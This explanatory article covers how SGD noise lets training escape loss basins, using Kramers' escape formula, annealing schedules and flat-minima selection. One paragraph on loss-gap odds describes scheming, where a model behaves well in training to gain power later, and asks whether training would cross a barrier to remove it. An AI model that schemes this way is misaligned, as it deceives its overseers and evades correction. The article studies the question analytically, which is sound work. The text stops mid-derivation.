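# Barrier crossing and escape rates between loss basins under stochastic gradient noise

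## Basins, barriers and minibatch noise

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its variants are the standard way to train neural networks. A network's *weights* are its adjustable numbers. Its *loss* is a number that measures how badly it does on its training data with its current weights. The *gradient* of the loss is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest. Plain gradient descent computes the gradient on all the data, moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats. SGD computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples (a *minibatch*), which takes far less computation but makes every step slightly wrong.

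Minibatch noise matters because a neural network's loss has many basins. Plain gradient descent settles in whichever one lies downhill from its starting point, while SGD can in principle escape. Physicists and chemists have long studied a similar problem, in which heat shakes a particle out of one energy well and into the next, and machine learning researchers have borrowed much of their theory.

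### Two wells

The loss of a network with a single weight can be drawn as a curve. In an invented example, this curve has two wells with a hump between them. The loss is 0.30 at the bottom of the left well, 0.29 at the bottom of the right well, and 0.50 at the top of the hump. The bottom of each well is a *minimum*, a point where no small change to the weight lowers the loss. The *basin* of a minimum is the set of weights from which gradient descent without noise converges to it. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (Mori, Ziyin and colleagues, 2021) uses the same definition. In this example, the left basin is everything to the left of the hump's top.

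The *barrier height*, ΔL, is the loss at the top of the hump minus the loss at the minimum that the run is leaving, so it is 0.20 for a run in the left well and 0.21 for a run in the right one. The *loss gap*, δ, is the difference in loss between the two minima, which is 0.01. The gap doesn't depend on the height of the hump, so it would still be 0.01 if the hump rose to a loss of 5.

With millions of weights, the top of the hump becomes a *saddle*, the lowest pass between two basins. Like a mountain pass, it slopes down to a valley ahead and a valley behind, and rises on either side. The *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, makes this precise. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. No curvature is negative at a minimum, while exactly one is negative at the saddles that matter here, and its eigenvector points along the escape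 route (Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020, *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*). A minimum is *sharp* if its curvatures are large and *flat* if they are small.

### The noise in a single step

One step of SGD is the step that full gradient descent would have taken, plus an error:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) + ηξₖ

Here θₖ is the weights after k steps, and ∇L is the gradient on all the data. The *learning rate* η sets the length of a step. The last term contains the *minibatch noise* ξₖ, which is the full gradient minus the gradient on the batch. SGD never computes the full gradient and the noise separately, but splitting them makes the theory possible. The noise averages to zero over all the batches SGD could have drawn.

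What remains is its spread, which the *noise covariance* C(θ) records for every direction at once. For a batch of B examples out of N, Mori and colleagues give

C(θ) = (1/B) · (N − B)/(N − 1) · [ (1/N) ∑ᵢ ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ − ∇L∇Lᵀ ]

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The square bracket measures how much the examples disagree about which way the weights should move. If they all had the same gradient, there would be no noise. There is also none when B equals N, since the middle factor is then zero and SGD turns into ordinary gradient descent. Batches are usually a tiny part of the data, though. With 50,000 examples and batches of 128 the middle factor is 0.997, so the covariance is close to the disagreement divided by B, and doubling the batch halves the variance.

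This noise persists at the bottom of a well. Li, Tai and E (2015), in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms*, analyzed a minimal example with one weight x and two training examples, whose losses are (x − 1)² − 1 and (x + 1)² − 1. The average loss is x², with its minimum at zero. The average gradient is zero there, but one example pushes the weight right with strength 2 and the other pushes it left equally hard, so a run with batches of one moves left or right with equal probability. For a run that starts at x = 1 with a learning rate of 0.005, their formula predicts a descent of about 260 steps, after which the weight fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Averages over 5,000 simulated runs agreed with the predicted mean and spread.

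A run in the left well of the picture similarly slides to the floor and then jitters there. It escapes only if an unlikely series of errors mostly pushes it the same way, against a slope that keeps pulling it back.

The noise in the toy example has the same strength everywhere, but in a network it varies from place to place and is *anisotropic*, meaning stronger in some directions than in others. It tends to be strongest where the curvature is large.

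### From steps to a diffusion

Most escape theories replace the sequence of steps by a continuous motion. Let time be t = kη, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so that one unit of time holds 1/η steps. Over that unit the gradient terms add up to roughly −∇L, since there are 1/η of them and each has a factor η. The errors are independent from step to step, so their variances add, and 1/η errors with variance η²C come to ηC. A continuous process with the same drift and the same spread is

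dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + (ηC(θ))^½ dW

where W is Brownian motion, the random path of a particle that molecules jostle from all sides. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, put the approximation on a rigorous footing and extended it to SGD with momentum. They also explain why the noise term has to carry a factor √η: the fluctuations of a real run shrink with the learning rate, and those of the equation must shrink with them.

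Because C contains 1/B, the learning rate and the batch size enter the noise only through the ratio η/B. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues argued in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) that this ratio is a key determinant of how SGD behaves and how wide a minimum it ends in, and their experiments supported this. Engineers apply the same idea in the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives similar equations for Adam and RMSprop, which adjust the step for each weight separately, and under those equations the learning rate should grow with the square root of the factor.

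In the simplest version, the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction and at every point. The *noise strength* D = ησ²/2 then plays the role of temperature in physics.

### What the diffusion leaves out

The equation matches SGD only in distribution. Averages over many runs from the same starting weights agree with averages over the diffusion, with an error that shrinks in proportion to η. The equation can therefore predict what fraction of runs has left a basin by a given time, but not whether a particular run will leave.

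The guarantee also covers only a fixed stretch of time, while escape can take much longer. *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent* (2017) derives from the diffusion that the mean time to leave a local minimum grows exponentially with 1/η. A smaller learning rate therefore improves the approximation but pushes the escape beyond the period the proof covers. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, conclude that the diffusion fails to capture the long-run behaviour of SGD in general, and they work with the discrete steps directly. The error may be limited, since *Exponential escape efficiency of SGD from sharp minima in non-stationary regime* (2021) finds that with Gaussian noise the discrete and continuous processes have the same mean exit time in the limit. This result helps least at large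 learning rates, where *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) finds the continuous theory insufficient and reworks the escape from a sharp minimum with finite steps.

Modelling minibatch noise as Brownian motion treats it as Gaussian, which it need not be. The usual justification is the central limit theorem, because a batch gradient is an average over many independent draws and such averages tend toward a Gaussian. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) states this as an explicit assumption. Xie and colleagues found a good match to a Gaussian on a small network for batches larger than 16. Independent draws are also an idealization, since a run usually shuffles the data and goes through all of it before repeating any example. The thesis *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) derives a different kind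 of continuous-time model for that procedure.

In *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) test whether the diffusion approximation holds for real networks. They observe that the existing proof needs an unrealistically small learning rate, and that simulating the diffusion directly takes too much computation. They instead modify SGD so that each step is shorter and combines the gradients of two independent batches, with weights that preserve the average gradient and amplify the noise. The method is ordinary SGD when a parameter l equals 1, and it converges to the diffusion as l grows. Test accuracy on standard image-recognition tasks stayed the same as l increased. Gradient descent with artificial Gaussian noise of matching covariance also did about as well as SGD on the image data set CIFAR-10, at around 89%. They also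 found that in networks with normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, the approximation holds only if the gradient stays small relative to its noise once training has levelled off, and very large batches break that condition.

These results are reassuring about accuracy and similar summary figures, but they are weaker evidence about escapes, because two processes can reach the same test accuracy and still cross barriers at quite different rates.

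### Whether training finds the better well

The run in the left well has a loss of 0.30, and the minimum on the other side of the barrier has a loss of 0.29. Every gradient is computed at the run's current weights, so the lower minimum can affect the outcome only if the run reaches it.

Given unlimited time, the loss gap does affect how SGD divides its time between the two wells. For a constant learning rate and uniform Gaussian noise, the 2024 analysis by Azizian and colleagues implies that this ratio eventually reaches about e^(δ/D), in favour of the lower well. Two of their qualifications matter for real training. When the noise varies across weight space, the minimum that SGD favours need not be the lowest. When the learning rate shrinks toward zero, as in the original 1950s version of SGD, a run's endpoint depends crucially on its starting point.

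How long the long run takes depends mainly on the barriers. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a test function of two weights that has three minima and two saddles in a row. The best minimum is at one end, and the runs start near the middle one. Some cross straight to the best minimum, while others first fall into the well at the opposite end, which is deeper than the middle one, and have to climb out. Over 500 runs at each learning rate η, the mean number of steps to the best minimum grew exponentially with 1/η, close to the predicted slope. The exponent is the largest climb a run may face on its way, divided by D. In this example, that climb is from the well at the wrong end to the last saddle. The exponent doesn't depend on the loss at the best minimum, so deepening that minimum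 would not, to leading order, make runs reach it sooner. This is a toy example with artificial noise and doesn't show how high the barriers in a network are, but it cleanly separates the effect of barrier height from that of the minimum's depth. Kramers' formula, published in physics in 1940, gives the waiting time for a single barrier.

The question is whether a real training run is long and noisy enough for a small δ to matter, or whether the basin it happens to enter first determines the result. This question comes up in writing about scheming, in which a model behaves well in training in order to gain power later for its own aims. Some argue that training would remove a schemer because its extra reasoning slightly lowers its performance. If a barrier separates the schemer from a slightly better model that does not scheme, this argument holds only if training crosses the barrier.

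There are four competing answers. Xie and colleagues argue that SGD escapes sharp minima so much faster than flat ones that it ends up selecting the flat ones. Others think that escape under real minibatch noise follows different laws, and for the mean-square loss Mori and colleagues derive one in which the ratio of the losses at the saddle and the minimum replaces their difference. A third view is that each run settles into a basin early in training and stays there, whatever the escape formulas imply in the limit. Finally, there may be no barrier to cross if low-loss paths connect the minima of large networks, as Draxler and colleagues reported in 2018.

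## Kramers' escape formula and the loss gaps that noise can act on

The physicist Hendrik Kramers derived his 1940 formula as a model of chemical reactions. Chemists had known since the work of van 't Hoff and Arrhenius in the 1880s that reaction rates depend exponentially on an activation energy divided by the temperature. Kramers supplied the factor in front of the exponential. In their review of the field, *Reaction-rate theory*, Hänggi, Talkner and Borkovec (1990) noted that several people had solved the most widely used case of his theory before him, and that he cited none of them.

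When friction is very strong, the particle has no momentum and moves at a speed set by the local force. Plain SGD behaves the same way, because each step uses only the current gradient. SGD with momentum is closer to a particle with inertia, for which Kramers found a different prefactor in front of the same exponential.

### The escape rate over one barrier

Let the loss L(θ) of a single weight have a minimum at a and the top of a hump at b, and let c be a point on the far side. The curvature is H_a at the minimum and H_b, a negative number, at the top. With noise of uniform strength D, the diffusion becomes

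dθ = −L′(θ) dt + √(2D) dW

Now imagine a very large number of runs at once, with density P(θ). The net flow of runs past a point is

J = −L′(θ) P(θ) − D P′(θ)

The slope carries runs downhill, and the noise spreads them from crowded places to empty ones.

In 1927, Farkas, who studied droplets forming in vapour, found a way to turn this into an escape rate. His method replaces every run that reaches c with a new one in the well, so that the flow becomes steady. The escape rate is then the flow over the hump divided by the number of runs in the well. Xie and colleagues give the calculation in their appendix.

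The first step is to count the runs in the well. Escapes are so rare that these runs have time to settle almost into equilibrium, where the net flow is zero. Setting J = 0 gives P(θ) = P(a) exp(−[L(θ) − L(a)]/D). Close to the minimum the loss is roughly L(a) + ½H_a(θ − a)², which makes the density a bell curve with variance D/H_a. The area under it is

n = P(a) √(2πD/H_a)

The second step is to find the flow. The expression for J is the same as

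J = −D e^(−L/D) · d/dθ [ e^(L/D) P ]

No runs enter or leave between a and c, so J has the same value all the way along. Dividing by the factor in front of the derivative and integrating from a to c, where P is zero, gives

J ∫ e^(L/D) dθ = D P(a) e^(L(a)/D)

Almost all of the integral comes from a small stretch around the top of the hump, because e^(L/D) is largest there. The loss there is roughly L(b) − ½|H_b|(θ − b)², so the integrand is another bell curve, with area e^(L(b)/D) √(2πD/|H_b|).

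Dividing the flow by the number of runs gives Kramers' formula:

escape rate = J/n = √(H_a |H_b|)/(2π) · exp(−ΔL/D)

The escape time is the inverse of the escape rate, τ = τ₀ exp(ΔL/D), with τ₀ = 2π/√(H_a |H_b|). The noise strength D cancels out of the prefactor and appears only in the exponent. The escape time does not depend on the loss at the other minimum.

The two bell curves are good approximations. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, gives an exact double integral for the one-dimensional case, and the formula follows from it as the noise becomes weak. Hänggi and colleagues also give the first correction, which makes the wait about 4% longer for the textbook double well L = θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 when ΔL/D is 10. A 10% error in the barrier height would change the same wait by a factor of 2.7, so in practice one needs an accurate barrier height.

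### Many weights

With many weights, H_a and H_b become Hessians, and the escape time is

τ = (2π/|λ|) · √( |det H_b| / det H_a ) · exp(ΔL/D)

where λ is the one negative eigenvalue at the saddle. The determinants compare the width of the pass with the width of the well. As Berglund explains, a broader pass shortens the wait, while a gentler curvature along the escape direction lengthens it. Physicists had this formula by the early 1960s, but a full mathematical proof came only in 2004.

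The formula holds only when the noise is weak enough that runs settle in the well before they leave it. Xie and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that ΔL/D should exceed 6. The formula also requires nonzero curvature in every direction at the minimum and the saddle. If one eigenvalue is zero, the formula gives a prefactor of zero or infinity, and the correct value depends on higher derivatives of the loss. This is a problem for neural networks, which have many almost flat directions.

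Finally, the derivation assumes one dominant path. If several separate passes lead out of the same well, their escape rates add. A thousand identical passes make escape a thousand times faster, which has the same effect as lowering a single barrier by D ln 1000, or about 7D. That is a large reduction for a barrier of 10D but a negligible one for a barrier of 1,000D.

### What the wait looks like

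The escape time τ is a mean, and individual escape times vary widely around it. In the limit of weak noise, they follow an exponential distribution, so the probability that a run is still in its basin after time t is exp(−t/τ). About 37% of runs are still there after time τ, and about 1% have left by τ/100.

Berglund's sketch of the proof explains why. It divides the run into long blocks of equal length. After each failed attempt to escape, the run falls back to the bottom of the well, and how high it climbed has no effect on later attempts. Each block is therefore effectively an independent attempt with the same tiny probability of success, so the expected time left before escape doesn't depend on how long the run has already been in the well.

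The crossing itself is quick. According to *An Eyring-Kramers law for slowly oscillating bistable diffusions* (2020), the time it takes grows only with the logarithm of the inverse noise amplitude, while the wait beforehand grows exponentially. A run's loss therefore fluctuates around one level for a long time, may briefly rise, and then settles at another level.

### The barrier sets the wait and the gap sets the odds

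In the two-well picture, runs cross in both directions. Eventually as many cross from left to right as from right to left, and the shares of runs in the two wells stop changing. The flow out of each well is its share divided by its escape time, so the shares must be in proportion to the escape times:

P_right / P_left = τ_right / τ_left = √(H_left / H_right) · exp(δ/D)

The loss and curvature at the top of the hump appear in both escape times and cancel in their ratio, so the ratio doesn't depend on either. If the two minima have equal curvature, the ratio reduces to the long-run odds mentioned earlier, exp(δ/D).

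In the table, the barrier is 0.1, the loss gap is 0.001, all curvatures are 1, and the learning rate is 0.1, so one unit of time is ten steps. The batch size changes across the table to vary the noise.

| D | ΔL/D | Final odds for the lower minimum | Mean wait in time units | Mean wait in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 1.05 | 930 | 9,300 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.11 | 140,000 | 1.4 million |
| 0.005 | 20 | 1.22 | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
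| 0.001 | 100 | 2.7 | 1.7 × 10⁴⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁴⁵ |

The first row is slightly outside the range where the formula is reliable. In the second, a run of a few million steps would cross the barrier a few times and would then have a 52.5% chance of being in the better well. Cutting the noise to a tenth raises that chance to 73%, but no run will last long enough to reach that probability. Noise strong enough to carry a run over the barrier is too strong for a gap one hundredth of the barrier's height to have much effect on which well the run ends up in.

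The batch size has such a large effect because it enters the exponent. *On Large Batch Training and Sharp Minima* (Dai and Zhu, 2021) gives Kramers' formula for SGD with D = ηβ/(2B), where β is the variance of the gradient on a single example. Doubling the batch halves D and squares the exponential factor, from about 22,000 in the second row to 485 million in the third. Halving the learning rate does the same and also doubles the number of steps in a unit of time.

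Curvature can easily outweigh a small loss gap. At D = 0.01, a gap of 0.001 changes the odds between the two wells by a factor of 1.11. A left well 22% sharper than the right one would produce the same factor with no gap. In many dimensions the curvature factor is √(det H_left / det H_right), and every direction contributes to it. If the left minimum were 0.1% sharper in each of 1,000 directions, the odds would favour the right one by a factor of 1.65. Dai and Zhu point out that for two minima of equal loss, these odds depend on neither the batch size nor the learning rate.

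These odds all describe the long run. Dai and Zhu warned in an earlier version of their work, *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), that results based only on the stationary distribution do not describe training of finite length, and that a deep network may take exponentially long to approach that distribution.

### A ceiling on the odds in a finite run

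Kramers' formula and the odds formula together limit how much a loss gap can matter in a run of length t. The derivation below is simple arithmetic on the two formulas, not a published theorem. It assumes uniform noise and equal curvatures, and it measures ΔL from the worse minimum because a run must leave that minimum for the lower loss to have any effect.

For the run to have a fair chance of crossing, t must be at least about τ₀ exp(ΔL/D). Taking logarithms gives

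1/D ≤ ln(t/τ₀) / ΔL

so the noise can't be too weak. Putting the largest allowed value of 1/D into exp(δ/D) gives

odds ≲ (t/τ₀)^(δ/ΔL)

With a barrier 100 times the gap and t/τ₀ = 10⁶, the ceiling on the odds is 10^0.06, or about 1.15. The odds reach this ceiling only if the noise strength is chosen to suit this particular barrier. Stronger noise makes the run cross more often but brings the odds closer to even, while the final odds would be better under weaker noise but the run doesn't reach them.

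The cutoff at "a fair chance of crossing" is rough, but a more careful calculation changes little. Suppose half the runs start in each well, and the share in each well changes at the rates in Kramers' formula. For the same barrier, gap and run length, the best constant noise strength gives odds of about 1.14. The even start matters because if every run began in the lower well and the noise were very weak, they would all end there regardless of the gap.

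The ceiling on the odds of ending in the better well depends far more on the ratio of the barrier to the gap than on the length of the run. When the barrier is 100 times the gap, a run a thousand times longer raises the ceiling only from 1.15 to 1.23, and odds of ten to one would need t/τ₀ = 10¹⁰⁰. At t/τ₀ = 10⁶, the ceiling is 1.01 if the barrier is 1,000 times the gap, about 4 if it is ten times the gap, and a million if the two are equal. The two wells described earlier, with a barrier of 0.20 and a gap of 0.01, have a ceiling of 2, so at best about two runs in three would end in the better well.

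A value of 10⁶ for t/τ₀ is generous, since it corresponds to 63 million steps with unit curvature and a learning rate of 0.1. Sharper wells have a shorter τ₀, but they also limit the learning rate, because gradient descent becomes unstable when η times the curvature exceeds 2. In one dimension, with similar curvatures at the minimum and the saddle, t/τ₀ therefore can't exceed about a third of the number of steps. In many dimensions, the determinants can make the prefactor much larger or smaller, although the small power δ/ΔL reduces the effect on the ceiling.

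When the curvatures differ, the ceiling applies only to the part of the odds that comes from the loss gap. The curvature factor does not depend on D, so its effect does not require weaker noise. A run long and noisy enough to cross the barrier can therefore be much more likely to end in the flatter of two minima, even though a small difference in loss barely changes the odds.

### Annealing and a decaying learning rate

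The learning rate usually falls toward the end of training, and the noise strength D falls with it. One might hope that a run could cross barriers early, while the noise is strong, and settle in the lower minimum later, when the noise is weak.

Simulated annealing is an older optimization method built on this idea. It makes random moves and lowers a temperature that controls how often it accepts uphill ones. Hajek proved in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988) how slowly the temperature has to fall. With the schedule T(t) = c/log(1 + t), the probability of being at a global minimum tends to 1 if and only if c is at least a critical depth d*. The National Research Council's *Probability and Algorithms* (1992) defines d* as the smallest number such that from every state some path leads to a global minimum without rising more than d* above its starting point. Robini and Reissman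 (2011) describe d* as the largest energy barrier between a non-optimal state and an optimal one. In the two-well picture, d* is the barrier height ΔL measured from the worse minimum.

A rough argument from Kramers' formula leads to the same condition. At time t, the exponential factor for a well of depth d is

exp(d/T) = (1 + t)^(d/c)

The chance of escaping in the next unit of time is roughly the inverse of this. If c is at least d, these chances add up to infinity over time, and the run is certain to escape eventually. If c is smaller, their sum is finite, and the run may stay in the well forever.

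Hajek's theorem also provides a check on the ceiling. Under the fastest schedule that still works, c equals ΔL, and the equilibrium odds at time t are

exp(δ/T) = (1 + t)^(δ/ΔL)

Cooling slowly enough eventually finds the lower minimum, but the odds in its favour improve only as t^(δ/ΔL), the same power of time as before. When the barrier is 100 times the gap, doubling those odds takes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as long.

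Cohn and Fielding (1999), in *Simulated annealing*, observe that practitioners consider schedules with a convergence guarantee too slow and usually prefer ones without it. Learning-rate schedules also decay much faster than Hajek's logarithmic schedule. To cut the temperature to a tenth, a logarithmic schedule has to raise the elapsed time to its tenth power, for example from 10⁶ to 10⁶⁰ units. A training run often cuts its learning rate to a tenth in a fraction of its length.

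While D is high, runs cross back and forth between the wells, and the odds between the wells follow the equilibrium odds for the current noise. As D falls, the escape time grows until it exceeds the time remaining. From then on, almost no run changes wells, and the odds freeze close to exp(δ/D_f), where D_f is the noise strength at which crossing stopped. In the table's second row, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces D from 0.01 to 0.001. The escape time rises from 140,000 units to about 10⁴⁴, and each unit takes a hundred steps instead of ten. The equilibrium odds at the new noise strength are 2.7, but the actual odds stay at 1.11, their value before the cut.

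The training loss still drops when the learning rate falls, often visibly, because each run jitters less and settles closer to the bottom of its own basin. This drop is not evidence that runs are moving to better basins. If D was already too low for crossings at the start, the runs never reached equilibrium across basins, and the odds of ending in each basin are the odds of starting there. A decaying learning rate therefore does not get around the ceiling, because it preserves whatever preference the noisier part of the run produced.

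### Uneven noise and the quasi-potential

Uniform noise allows one number, ΔL, to describe the difficulty of an escape. Where the noise varies with position or direction, a climb of a given height is easier in some parts of weight space than in others. Around 1970, Wentzell and Freidlin developed a theory that covers such cases, which assigns each path a measure of how unlikely it is.

Over a short time dt, the diffusion moves the weights by −∇L dt plus a Gaussian error with covariance ηC dt. Following a path φ(t) that differs from the downhill one requires a particular series of errors, and multiplying their Gaussian probabilities gives a total of roughly exp(−S/η), where

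S(φ) = ½ ∫ (φ̇ + ∇L)ᵀ C(φ)⁻¹ (φ̇ + ∇L) dt

and φ̇ is the velocity along the path. Rolling downhill costs nothing, since φ̇ = −∇L makes the integrand zero. Moving uphill is expensive where the noise is weak and cheap where it is strong. In a direction with no noise at all, the inverse of C does not exist and no error can push the weights that way. This is a real possibility for networks, because N examples can produce noise in at most N − 1 independent directions at any one point.

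The *quasi-potential* Q(z) is the smallest action of any path from the minimum to the point z, however long the path takes. For weak noise, the mean escape time grows like exp(Q*/η), where Q* is the lowest value of Q(z) on the edge of the basin. Escape is most likely at the point where Q(z) = Q*.

With uniform noise, Q/η is just ΔL/D. Berglund shows this by expanding the square, which leaves one term proportional to the height climbed and another that vanishes if the path runs up the slope exactly as gradient descent would run down it. The cheapest escape is thus a descent played backwards. With one weight and noise of varying strength, the same algebra gives

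Q = 2 ∫ L′(θ)/C(θ) dθ

taken from the minimum to the top of the hump. Each bit of the climb counts in inverse proportion to the noise variance at that point. If the variance is twice as large over the upper half of a climb as over the lower half, the exponent is a quarter smaller than it would be with the weaker noise throughout.

The final odds also change, because they now depend on the difference between two quasi-potentials rather than the loss gap. If the noise variance in the two-well picture is 10% larger everywhere on the right, the effective barrier from that side is 0.21/1.1, or about 0.19, compared with 0.20 from the left. For weak enough noise, most runs would then end up in the left well, even though its loss is higher. The ceiling on the odds still holds to leading order, with Q replacing the barrier and the difference between the two values of Q replacing the loss gap.

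With many weights, the quasi-potential usually has no such simple formula and has to be found by searching for the path of least action. The prefactor is even harder to find. According to *An Eyring-Kramers law for slowly oscillating bistable diffusions*, Bouchet and Reygner have proposed a formula for it in systems whose motion does not simply follow the slope of a potential, but they based it on formal calculations, not a full proof. Theories of SGD with realistic noise therefore have to assume a relation between C and the loss, usually one that ties C to the curvature.

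## The view that escape rates select flat minima

Minibatch noise tends to grow with the curvature, so SGD perturbs the weights more in a sharp basin than in a flat one. If the effect is big enough, runs end in flat minima even though the algorithm never measures sharpness. Researchers care about this because networks in flat minima often generalize better to data outside the training set.

### Stronger noise and flatter minima

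Jastrzębski and colleagues gave the idea early experimental support. They trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000, and kept those that fitted the training data almost perfectly. Among these, networks trained with a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, tended to have a smaller top Hessian eigenvalue and better accuracy on held-out data. They also trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with noise that rose and fell in cycles. At the best validation score, the cyclic schedules gave a top eigenvalue between 9 and 11 and test accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 19 and about 88% under a constant learning rate. Cycling the batch size worked about as well as cycling the learning rate, which suggests that the effect comes from the noise rather than the step length.

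The stability limit on η times the curvature could explain part of this, since a larger learning rate makes the sharpest minima unstable even without noise. But this simple form of the limit doesn't explain the effect of batch size at a fixed learning rate.

The theory in the same work describes a run that has already settled in one basin. It assumes that the loss there is a quadratic bowl with its minimum at zero, and that the noise covariance is H/B. In a direction with curvature λ, the noise then adds variance at the rate ηλ/B, while the slope pulls the weights back at the rate λ. The two balance at a variance of η/(2B), whatever the curvature, and the average loss is

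E[L] = (η/4B) · Tr(H)

where Tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures. Of two runs with the same average loss, the one with the larger η/B must therefore be in the flatter place.

This equation doesn't explain how a run gets from a sharp basin to a flat one. To explain that step, Jastrzębski and colleagues used the long-run odds under uniform noise, whose assumptions they called too restrictive for practical training. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, checked the relation between noise and width numerically and found that it may fail outside the special case where the covariance matches the Hessian.

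### Noise that lines up with the curvature

The direction of the noise matters as well as its strength. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, start a run exactly at a minimum and calculate how far its expected loss rises in a short time t:

E[L(θₜ)] − L(θ₀) ≈ (ηt/2) · Tr(HC)

The indicator Tr(HC) is the sum, over the eigenvectors of H, of the curvature times the noise variance along each one. Noise along a steep direction raises the loss, while the same noise along a flat direction moves the weights without raising it. For a fixed total variance, Tr(HC) is largest when all the noise is along the steepest direction.

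Zhu and colleagues state two conditions under which aligned noise works better than uniform noise of the same total variance. Let λ₁ be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian for a network with n weights, and let u₁ be the corresponding eigenvector.

1. The curvature is very uneven. All but a few of the eigenvalues are below λ₁n^(−α), for some α greater than ½.
2. The noise favours the steepest direction. For some positive constant q, the variance along u₁ is at least q · λ₁ · Tr(C)/Tr(H). In other words, that direction's share of the noise is at least q times its share of the total curvature.

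Under these conditions, the indicator for aligned noise exceeds the one for uniform noise by a factor of order q · n^(2α−1). With a million weights, α = 0.75 and q = 1, the factor is about 1,000. The indicator is smaller for uniform noise because nearly all of that noise's variance is in directions that are almost flat.

A toy test with two weights had one sharp and one flat minimum with the same loss. Each kind of noise was tested in 100 runs starting from the sharp minimum. Runs with noise along the steepest direction reached the flat minimum most often, and runs with uniform noise of equal size reached it much less often. A larger experiment used a network of 11,330 weights and 1,200 Fashion-MNIST images, 200 of them with random labels. Full-batch gradient descent first took the network to a sharp minimum with 100% training accuracy. From there, SGD and artificial noise aligned with the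 Hessian moved the network to flatter regions with better test accuracy, while uniform noise of the same size left it at the sharp minimum. Experiments with VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, gave similar results.

These experiments make a good case that the shape of the noise matters. They tell us less about barriers, because Zhu and colleagues inferred escape from changes in sharpness and accuracy without locating a saddle. The indicator also describes only the start of the climb out of a basin, and it is mathematically linked to escape only through an upper bound, so a small value makes a quick escape unlikely but a large one doesn't guarantee it. Late in the Fashion-MNIST run, the indicator had fallen by a factor of about ten million, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that the network had reached minima "almost impossible to escape from".

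### Why the covariance resembles the Hessian

A classifier's loss on one example is usually ℓ = −log p, where p is the probability that it assigns to the correct label. Differentiating twice gives

∇²ℓ = ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ − (1/p)∇²p

Averaged over the data, the left side is the Hessian H. The first term on the right averages to B times the noise covariance, because the mean gradient is almost zero near a minimum. The last term averages to zero if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels: weighting (1/p)∇²p by p and adding over all labels gives the second derivative of the sum of the probabilities, which is always 1. What remains is

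C ≈ H/B

Jastrzębski and colleagues set out this argument in an appendix, and Xie and colleagues tested the result. For a three-layer network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the entries of C and H/B had a correlation of up to 0.999. On Avila, a data set for identifying the scribes of a medieval Bible, C was 1.004 times H/B. The relation held approximately even for random weights, although the derivation gives no reason to expect this.

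### The escape time

Xie and colleagues then put this covariance into Kramers' calculation. Along the escape direction, the noise strength becomes ηH_ae/(2B) near the minimum and η|H_be|/(2B) near the saddle. They split the climb into a lower part of height sΔL, where the first strength applies, and an upper part of height (1 − s)ΔL, where the second applies. Each part adds its height divided by its noise strength to the exponent, so that

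τ = (2π/|H_be|) · exp[ (2BΔL/η) · ( s/H_ae + (1 − s)/|H_be| ) ]

H_ae is the curvature at the minimum along the escape direction e, and H_be is the negative curvature at the saddle along the same direction. The number s lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the path. The proof uses Kramers' assumptions of weak noise and near-equilibrium inside the well, plus the assumption that the most likely path follows an eigenvector of the Hessian.

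The determinants in Kramers' prefactor cancel because the noise now grows with the curvature in every direction. Runs therefore spread equally far in all directions, and the widths of the well and the pass no longer affect the escape rate. The only curvature that still affects it is the curvature along the escape direction.

In the table, B = 32, η = 0.1 and ΔL = 0.1. The curvature has the same magnitude at the minimum and at the saddle, so the exponent does not depend on s and equals 64 divided by that magnitude.

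| Curvature | Exponent | Mean wait in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 | 3,800 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 4.6 million |
| 2 | 32 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1 | 64 | 3.9 × 10²⁹ |

Under SGD noise, a tenfold drop in curvature makes the wait to escape about 10²⁶ times longer. With one weight and uniform noise, the same drop would make it ten times longer. Xie and colleagues describe this contrast by saying that SGD favours flat minima exponentially, while gradient descent with added uniform noise favours them only polynomially.

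The theory has no independent estimate of the noise partway between the minimum and the saddle, so the formula uses s in its place. The curvature along the path is positive at the minimum and negative at the saddle, so it must pass through zero between them. If the noise were |H|/B there too, it would vanish while the slope still pulled the run back, and in the continuous model no run could get past that point. Xie and colleagues claim the relation only near minima and saddles, and in a real network the gradients of individual examples generally still differ where the curvature is zero, so some noise remains.

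### How much loss a flatter minimum can make up for

In their proposition on minima selection, Xie and colleagues apply the rule that the long-run share of runs in each valley is proportional to its escape time. With this rule, the escape formula can be used to calculate how much difference in loss offsets a given difference in curvature.

Take two minima on either side of one saddle, with nearly equal curvature H along the path and the same s. If one minimum is lower by δ, its barrier is higher by δ, which adds

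(2B/η) · δ/H

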